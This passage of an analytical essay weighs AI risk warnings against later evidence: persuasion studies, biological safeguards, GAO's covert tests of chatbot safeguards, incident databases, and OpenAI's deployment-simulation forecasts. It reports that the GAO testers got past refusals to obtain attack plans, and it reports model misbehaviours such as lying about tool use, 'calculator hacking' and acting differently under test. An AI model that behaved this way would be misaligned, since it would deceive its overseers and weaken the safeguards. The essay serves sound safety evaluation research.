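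*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that earlier work had found attitude shifts of ten percentage points or more. It also tested behaviour, inviting people to sign something after the conversation and counting only those who completed every step, and found sizeable effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models did better than expert human persuaders.

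These results suggest that chatbots can be more persuasive than leaflets, but participants in such experiments have agreed to a conversation and generally finish it. In the election studies, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear whether the effects would appear in real political settings (Nature Asia, 2025).

### Hard to find in politics

The most direct test of that question so far is the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Its result fits the earlier research it cites, including 49 field experiments in which contact from election campaigns had minimal persuasive effects.

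The two sets of findings can both be right. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot moves people by ten points, a third of the shift lasts until election day, and 5% of voters have such a conversation. The average shift across all voters would be 10 × ⅓ × 0.05, or about 0.17 points. If the other side also uses chatbots, part of that shift would cancel out. A persuasion test measures the model's skill but not the number of people it reaches, which matters just as much.

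Spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections shows that political groups have adopted the technology, but not that the advertisements changed any votes or worked better than ones made by people.

The effects of influence operations are just as hard to judge. Russia's operation during the 2016 US election employed 400 people, published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height, and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Researchers still debate what it achieved, even though it is one of the most closely studied influence operations, so they could easily miss the effect of a smaller one that uses AI.

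The best argument that harm from persuasion has gone unseen is that polls can't reliably detect a shift as small as the one in the example above. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, almost twenty times that shift. Such a shift could still decide a very close election, and nobody could prove it afterwards. It is also reasonable to think the harm is delayed, because the evidence that models out-persuade experts is recent and campaigns are still learning to use them. There is less reason to think OpenAI's ban on political campaigning prevented the harm, since campaigns can use other companies' models.

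The evidence counts against manipulation on the scale of the old Critical threshold. A model that could convince almost anyone of almost anything should have produced more than a small effect in eight weeks. Mass manipulation by AI has not been seen, though it is unclear whether AI has had small effects on votes.

### Biological safeguards as a precaution

No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, but developers have taken precautions against one. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make a known biological weapon. In July, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology. It did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

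The warning was about novices. For more sophisticated users, such as trained scientists, Anthropic says its evaluations clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help with dangerous research. It can't say the same of its newest models, so it launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block a much wider range of biological questions.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes five cases of research that could support biological weapons, and says no private company had published such evidence before. All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

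| Subject of the research | Claude's part in it | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Editing of research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Avian influenza in mammals | Planning and data analysis over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A complete draft of a grant application in about an hour | Allowed it |
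| Animal venoms, mainly for new medicines | A catalogue of molecules and software to design new ones | Mostly allowed it |
| Toxins | Computer-aided redesign and progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

None of these cases confirms the predicted harm, since nobody was hurt and the research had possible benefits as well as dangers. A search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic writes that the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats "currently uplifted by Claude".

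These cases suggest the threat model was too narrow. The safeguards of 2025 were meant to stop novices from making known weapons, but the people involved had training, laboratories and often state support. Anthropic's classifier was designed to target known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, so it let through most of the venom and toxin work, which concerned new compounds. If work like this ever caused harm, the biology evaluations would have flagged the right ability, but the safeguards would have been built to block a different route to harm.

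The cases also give mixed evidence about whether safeguards prevent harm. The influenza researcher had to use older, weaker models, and Anthropic estimates that they provided little more than clerical help. The chikungunya scientists used another company's research platform. Its operator regained access to Claude within days of being banned and began using a competitor's model for the questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic's safeguards limited what Claude contributed, but the research continued.

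Delay is a more plausible explanation. Making a biological weapon can take months or years of laboratory work, and fewer than two years have passed since the first of these safeguards was introduced. An attack could also have gone unnoticed. Anthropic points out that chikungunya circulates naturally, so a deliberate release would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak. Weapons programmes can stay hidden even from their own staff. Most of the thousands of researchers at the Soviet Union's Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

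### The GAO's covert tests

If safeguards explain the absence of attacks, they should be hard to get past. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO gave two of the platforms a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and the other two a scenario about a physical attack on the power grid, but it did not ask about biology.

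All four platforms produced plans that could help an attacker, each in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Every platform's safeguards responded, for example by refusing requests or suspending an account, but GAO got around them. GAO judged the plans feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, but in GAO's assessment the platforms mattered because they assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months.

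This is good evidence that refusals alone would not stop a determined person from getting help with this kind of attack. It is much weaker evidence about biology, where developers have added dedicated classifiers. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO assigned the platforms to the scenarios at random. But each scenario had only two platforms, so the results can't show which company's safeguards are best. GAO's summary doesn't mention a control group that planned the same attacks with only a search engine, so the saving in time is GAO's estimate and not a measured uplift.

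Besides a feasible plan, an attack requires someone who wants to carry it out, can obtain the materials and can avoid the police. If bombings planned with chatbots remain rare even though people can get around the chatbots' refusals, something else must be preventing most attacks. The same may be true of biological attacks, for which the materials and skills are much harder to get.

### What the absence of harm can show

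Even if every attack so far had failed, that would be weak evidence that the danger is low. Suppose five groups each attempt an attack with AI help, and all five fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of five failures is (1 − p)⁵, which falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.45. Five failures are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 45%.

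| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest success rate compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Nobody outside the intelligence services has a reliable count of biological weapons attempts, and the services may not have one either. If there have been no attempts, the absence of observed harm is compatible with any success rate.

Poor detection loosens the limits further. If only half of successful attacks are ever recognised as attacks, five attempts with no known success are compatible with a success rate of up to 90%. The same applies if investigators recognise an attack but never learn that the attacker used AI.

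The number of years without an attack is a more useful measure, provided the warning implied how often attacks should happen. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to cause one biological attack per decade, on average, or none at all. Even at one attack per decade, there is an 86% chance of seeing none in the first 18 months, so after 18 months without an attack this person should lower the probability of that rate only from 50% to 46%. If the warning had predicted one attack per month, the same 18 months would have almost ruled it out.

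The absence of known harm is stronger evidence of low risk when the harm would be frequent and leave traces. OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 described harms of this kind, such as spam and fake articles, so a few years with little known harm were good evidence that the model was not very dangerous. The absence of known harm is a poor guide to the risk from persuasion, whose small effects could be frequent and leave almost no trace, or from biological attacks, which would be rare.

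When a developer protects every model it flags, nobody sees what the unprotected models would have done. If no attacks follow, the models may be harmless, or they may be dangerous but well guarded. Models from less careful companies offer a rough comparison. If equally capable models with weak safeguards are widely available for years and still no attack follows, the safeguards on the others can't be the main reason. This comparison only works if the models really are equally capable and people have had enough time to misuse them.

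### Is a false alarm worth its cost?

A precaution can be sensible even if the harm never comes, because evidence from real attacks arrives only after people have been harmed. A footnote in OpenAI's framework says that new kinds of severe risk may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $200 billion in damage, and safeguards halve that chance. They prevent an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $200 billion, or $100 million, in damage per year, and are worth having if they cost less than that. Yet even without them, there would be a 98% chance of no attack in twenty years. Someone looking back on twenty years without an attack would probably conclude, wrongly, that the safeguards were a waste of money.

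This argument's weakness is that its first number is a guess. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the same safeguards prevent only $1 million in damage per year. Nobody can tell from the record of attacks which estimate is right, so a company could use the argument to defend almost any precaution against a large enough disaster. The argument needs support from other evidence. In biology, the trials in which AI helped novices with planning and written questions provide some, though there is less from the laboratory.

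Critics of such precautions can also argue that months spent testing for biological weapons leave less time to test how a chatbot treats someone in crisis. OpenAI has admitted that it reviewed general behaviour less rigorously than tracked risks. GAO's scenarios show a similar imbalance. A car bomb may well be more likely than an epidemic, but it fits none of the three tracked categories because it would probably kill too few people to count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, and the information needed to build one is not new.

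This objection is strongest when the same people and money would go to the neglected problem, which isn't guaranteed. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, it did not announce that the effort would go to another test. A company can also address more than one risk at a time. Anthropic recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives without relaxing its rules on biology.

The harm a false alarm does also depends on whom it affects. Holding back GPT-2 left other researchers without the full model for nine months, which was a small loss given an uncertain warning. The biological safeguards do more harm because they restrict scientists who want to develop vaccines and cures, and this harm grows as models become more useful for research. Anthropic now argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for users it has vetted. If the vetting works,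 legitimate researchers would lose less to a false alarm, and the safeguards could stay in place for longer without proof that the danger is real.

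## Studies that compare warnings with later outcomes

A single failure, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update, shows that developers can miss a harm. To estimate how often they do, researchers have to compare many warnings with many outcomes. Two studies have done this using databases of AI incidents, and OpenAI has checked its own forecasts of how its models would behave. None of this work tests a dangerous-capability evaluation, but it is the closest substitute, since nobody seems to have published a study that matches the test results in developers' system cards to later incidents.

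### Warnings from developers

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and many people add a model card, a short document that describes the model and sometimes its risks. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 of these cards in July 2024 and extracted the risks that developers mentioned. They compared these risks with 967 from the MIT Risk Repository, which compiles researchers' lists, and with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public archive based on media reports. The table gives the share of each source in each of five of their seven categories.

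| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The other two categories, bias and technical failure, account for about 81% of developers' risks and 51% of incidents. Developers therefore wrote mostly about problems that do occur, but they neglected malicious use, even though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. This neglect makes sense, because someone who tests a model alone will notice its mistakes but not what a scammer might do with it.

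The developers' percentages are less reliable than they look. Of the 64,116 cards with a section on risks, about 85% had nothing substantive in that section, and most of the sections were exact copies of others. Rao and colleagues included the copies in their counts, so the percentages partly reflect which text people happened to paste.

A small share also doesn't mean that few developers gave the warning. If every card listed twenty risks, including fraud, fraud would make up only 5% of the risks even though every developer had mentioned it. The study compares totals, so it can't show whether a particular model's card listed the harms that later involved that model. Many warnings are also too vague to check this way. One developer warned that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to deepfake scams or to almost any other misuse of video.

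### Warnings to investors

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real test by matching each incident to warnings from the company involved. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and found 1,901 in which a company had filed reports before and after the incident. An AI model then assigned each incident, and each relevant passage in the filings, to one of 24 types of risk.

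| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system malfunctions, makes errors or comes under attack, but for only 2% of social harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Those figures include companies that added the risk only after the incident. The shares fall to 62% and 1% when only earlier warnings are counted, which is a fairer test of prediction.

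Differences in how careful companies are don't fully explain the gap, since Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned of 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms. The size of the gap depends on how finely the researchers sort the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of social harms that companies never disclosed falls from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counts as a warning about damage to public information.

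Companies now warn of far more types of risk, and the share of incidents whose type they never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This is probably due more to companies following a trend than to foresight. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of risk, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the launch of ChatGPT, and only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous year. In a sample the researchers checked, almost half of the valid matches between warnings and incidents rested on general statements. For example, Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning that its Bing chatbot would make things up.

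A company could get a perfect score in this study by listing all 24 types of risk every year, because Allmendinger and colleagues started from incidents and looked for earlier warnings. That method counts harms that had no warning, but it misses warnings that no harm followed. Earlier research they cite found that companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer breaches later, but the link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to disclose such risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. Safety frameworks could become less informative in the same way if developers flag every new model for the same dangers, because the flags would no longer help anyone tell the models apart.

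A missing disclosure also doesn't mean that the company failed to foresee the harm. It may have known about a danger to society but left it out because it was unlikely to cost investors anything. Allmendinger and colleagues interpret the gap similarly, as evidence that companies disclose the harms that somebody can make them pay for.

The study excluded private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so its sample leaves out most of the companies whose evaluations are relevant here. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, partly because many reports of misuse name no company that provided or deployed the AI.

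Both studies compare written warnings, rather than capability evaluation scores, with incidents. They make it more plausible that developers overlook common harms that depend on how people use a model, but they can't show whether a high score on a hacking or biology evaluation predicts harm.

### What incident databases leave out

Both studies also share the biases of incident databases, which rely largely on news reports. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, explain that the two databases they used define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years rarely appear. Sensational cases such as deepfakes may be overrepresented, while people hide some uses of AI at work or school. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents they studied, more than any other cause, but this may partly reflect what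 journalists find interesting.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children. They attributed 196 (15%) mainly to a technical failure of the model and 779 to the way people deployed, governed or relied on the system. They conclude that testing models alone can't anticipate the harms most often recorded for children.

Despite its title, the study doesn't compare any benchmark score with an incident. Its 15% figure also depends on a debatable classification rule. When Snapchat's chatbot discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, Jiao and colleagues classified this as a problem of context. A developer could reasonably call it a model failure and could have tested for it. The people who classified the incidents agreed only moderately about causes, and Jiao and colleagues call those results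 provisional.

Even a well-classified count can't show by itself whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that it combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × chance that a harm is recorded

Exposure is how often people are in situations that could harm them, for example the number of relevant conversations with a chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues use the example of chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They also estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots to seek support for thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot responded badly.

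| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the database | 2 | 12 |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. Neither change resembles the sixfold rise in the database. The estimates are rough because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures to all chatbots. The 60% figure is probably much too high, because OpenAI measured bad responses in conversations it had selected for being difficult. Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell.

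The chance that a harm is recorded also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that incident reports increase when AI attracts attention and decrease as it becomes routine. Companies' own reports of misuse have a different bias, because they depend on how much each company spends on detection.

The incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' study go back less than eleven years, so rare catastrophes are almost certain to be missing. If one does happen, it will be one entry among thousands. An attack that killed 10,000 people would count as much as Google's image search showing a Barbie doll as the first female "CEO". These databases can help identify common harms that developers neglect, but they can't show whether developers spend too much effort on biological weapons.

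### Forecasting how a model will behave

A developer can avoid the bias of news reports by measuring how its own models behave in real use. Ordinary benchmarks don't reliably predict that behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

OpenAI has developed an alternative called deployment simulation, which tests a new model on real conversations that people had with an earlier one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

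1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Use another AI model to check each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The rates it finds are the forecast.
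5. After release, use the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

For example, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce hateful content in 25.1 of every 100,000 replies, up from 17.9 for the previous model. After release, the rate was 39.0, so the simulation correctly predicted an increase but underestimated its size.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They publicly registered their first forecasts before the model's release. They then improved the method and replaced the forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models are weaker evidence because they were retrospective, so the researchers could have adjusted the method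 to suit outcomes they already knew.

Models rarely identify the simulation as a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is therefore less likely to distort the forecast.

### How accurate the forecasts were

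OpenAI compared the simulation with a set of adversarial prompts, real messages that had previously led its models to misbehave. It already used these prompts to help decide whether to release a model. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases, only four of which concerned GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and the adversarial prompts in 7. In three of the six cases that the prompts got wrong, they had drawn no extremist content from either model, so they indicated no change.

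This comparison makes the simulation look somewhat better than it would in practice, because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 and the prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

A developer deciding whether to release a model knows only how large a change the simulation predicts. Based on the rounded rates in the publication, the simulation predicted at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. That is still quite good, but the sample is small.

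A harder test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that every rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (P = 0.66). The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
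| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts the model had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was more useful for behaviours that changed more. It beat the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates moved at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates moved less. A forecast of no change is hard to beat when little changes. Developers most need to know about large changes, so the method can still be useful despite failing the overall test.

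The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation underestimated the rate by a factor of 21, whereas the no-change assumption would have been off by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This seems plausible but needs checking on another release.

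The error for emotional reliance is more worrying, given the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. The simulation predicted a slightly lower rate than the previous model's, but the actual rate was two and a half times as high. The 13 cases above exclude this behaviour because OpenAI had no adversarial-prompt results to compare it with.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts and a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. The behaviours range from about one to several hundred cases per 100,000 replies, so someone who predicted only that common problems would stay common and rare ones rare would also get a high correlation.

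### What the forecasts validate

When these forecasts succeed, they validate the simulation as a way to estimate how often a model will write certain kinds of reply, but not how many people those replies will harm. A rate of 39 hateful replies per 100,000 doesn't show who read them, whether the user had asked for them or what happened next.

The comparison could also hide grading mistakes, because the same AI graders produce both the forecast and the measured outcome. If the graders overlook a subtle kind of manipulation, they will overlook it both times, and the two rates will agree even though both are wrong.

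Like a small A/B test, the simulation can't measure rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, but it would occur about 80 times a week if 800 million people each had one conversation a week.

Deliberate misuse is even harder to forecast this way. OpenAI left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from programmers who connect their own software to its models. It also used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. A careful attacker's conversations could easily be among those excluded.

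Even complete records would only describe what people asked of an older model. Few attackers will ask a model to take over a company's network if they know it can't, so the old conversations contain few such requests. If the new model can do it, attackers may start asking. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show the method would work after a sudden jump in capabilities, which dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to detect.

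The method looks more promising for accidents involving AI agents. An unreleased agent could do damage if a developer tested it on live systems, so OpenAI had another model imitate the responses of files, websites and other tools. It tried this on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. When a third model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Such simulations might show that a new agent tends to exceed its instructions during ordinary work, if it does so often enough to appear in the sample.

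Researchers outside OpenAI can also run a cruder version of this exercise. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. The forecast rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's own recent data.

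### How to check a dangerous-capability evaluation

Deployment simulation's most useful feature is that it produces a forecast that later events can contradict. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar step for risk management in general, in which developers compare real outcomes with their earlier risk analyses. They note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a US government framework both call for monitoring after release. But monitoring can test a prediction only if someone recorded it beforehand.

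The template that Mengesha and colleagues developed for tracking incidents would help researchers compare warnings with later outcomes. It specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count, and over what period. A prediction about hacking might concern hospitals with internet-connected computer systems. The event would be a break-in through an exploit that an AI model wrote, and the period would be the year after release. The developer would forecast the number of such break-ins with and without the new model, ideally as a range.

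Researchers then need to compare the forecast with a simple baseline, such as assuming that last year's number will stay the same or that the existing trend will continue. These assumptions require no testing, and OpenAI's results show that they can be hard to improve on. If break-ins were already rising by 30% a year, a correct prediction that they would rise is not evidence that the evaluation helped.

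Developers would also have to make predictions for models with low scores and for harms they don't consider serious. If they record only their warnings, they can count false alarms but not the harms they missed. Allmendinger and colleagues' study can count missed harms but not false alarms.

Safeguards complicate the comparison further, because developers protect their highest-scoring models most heavily. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing models with similar scores but different safeguards. A developer could also issue separate forecasts for the model with and without its safeguards, although normally only the forecast with safeguards could be checked.

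Someone who doesn't know the scores should decide which incidents count. That person would need to know which model the attackers used and what it contributed, details that news reports seldom include. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that mandatory reports could provide much better evidence. A draft of the EU code committed developers to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and to analyse its causes. However, Mengesha and colleagues found that the EU's AI law doesn't require authorities to publish the reports they receive under it. California's reporting law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Regulators may therefore be able to run this check before independent researchers can.

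Even regulators would struggle to measure exposure to deliberate attacks, because attackers don't disclose their activity and failed attacks often go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they couldn't determine whether the danger was rising or falling.

The last requirement is having enough events to detect a change. Suppose a developer predicts that a model will double the number of attacks of a certain kind. The table shows the chance of detecting the increase after one year, using a test that wrongly reports an increase at most 5% of the time. The figures are for a case where attacks happen independently, investigators find all of them, and the normal rate is known.

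| Normal number of attacks per year | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|
| 100 | Over 99% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 2% |

Researchers can compare warnings with later outcomes for common cybercrime. Biological attacks are too rare for this, because even if a warning correctly predicted that their rate would double, a year of data would almost never show the increase.

For rarer harms, developers could forecast a warning sign that occurs more often. Before releasing a model with a high hacking score, a company could predict how many accounts per million will try to use it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. It would then count those accounts with the same detection system it used for the previous model, so that better detection wouldn't look like more misuse. The count wouldn't measure the damage done or include attackers the company failed to notice,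 but it would test whether people attempt more attacks with higher-scoring models. A company with good records of misuse could start with its next release.
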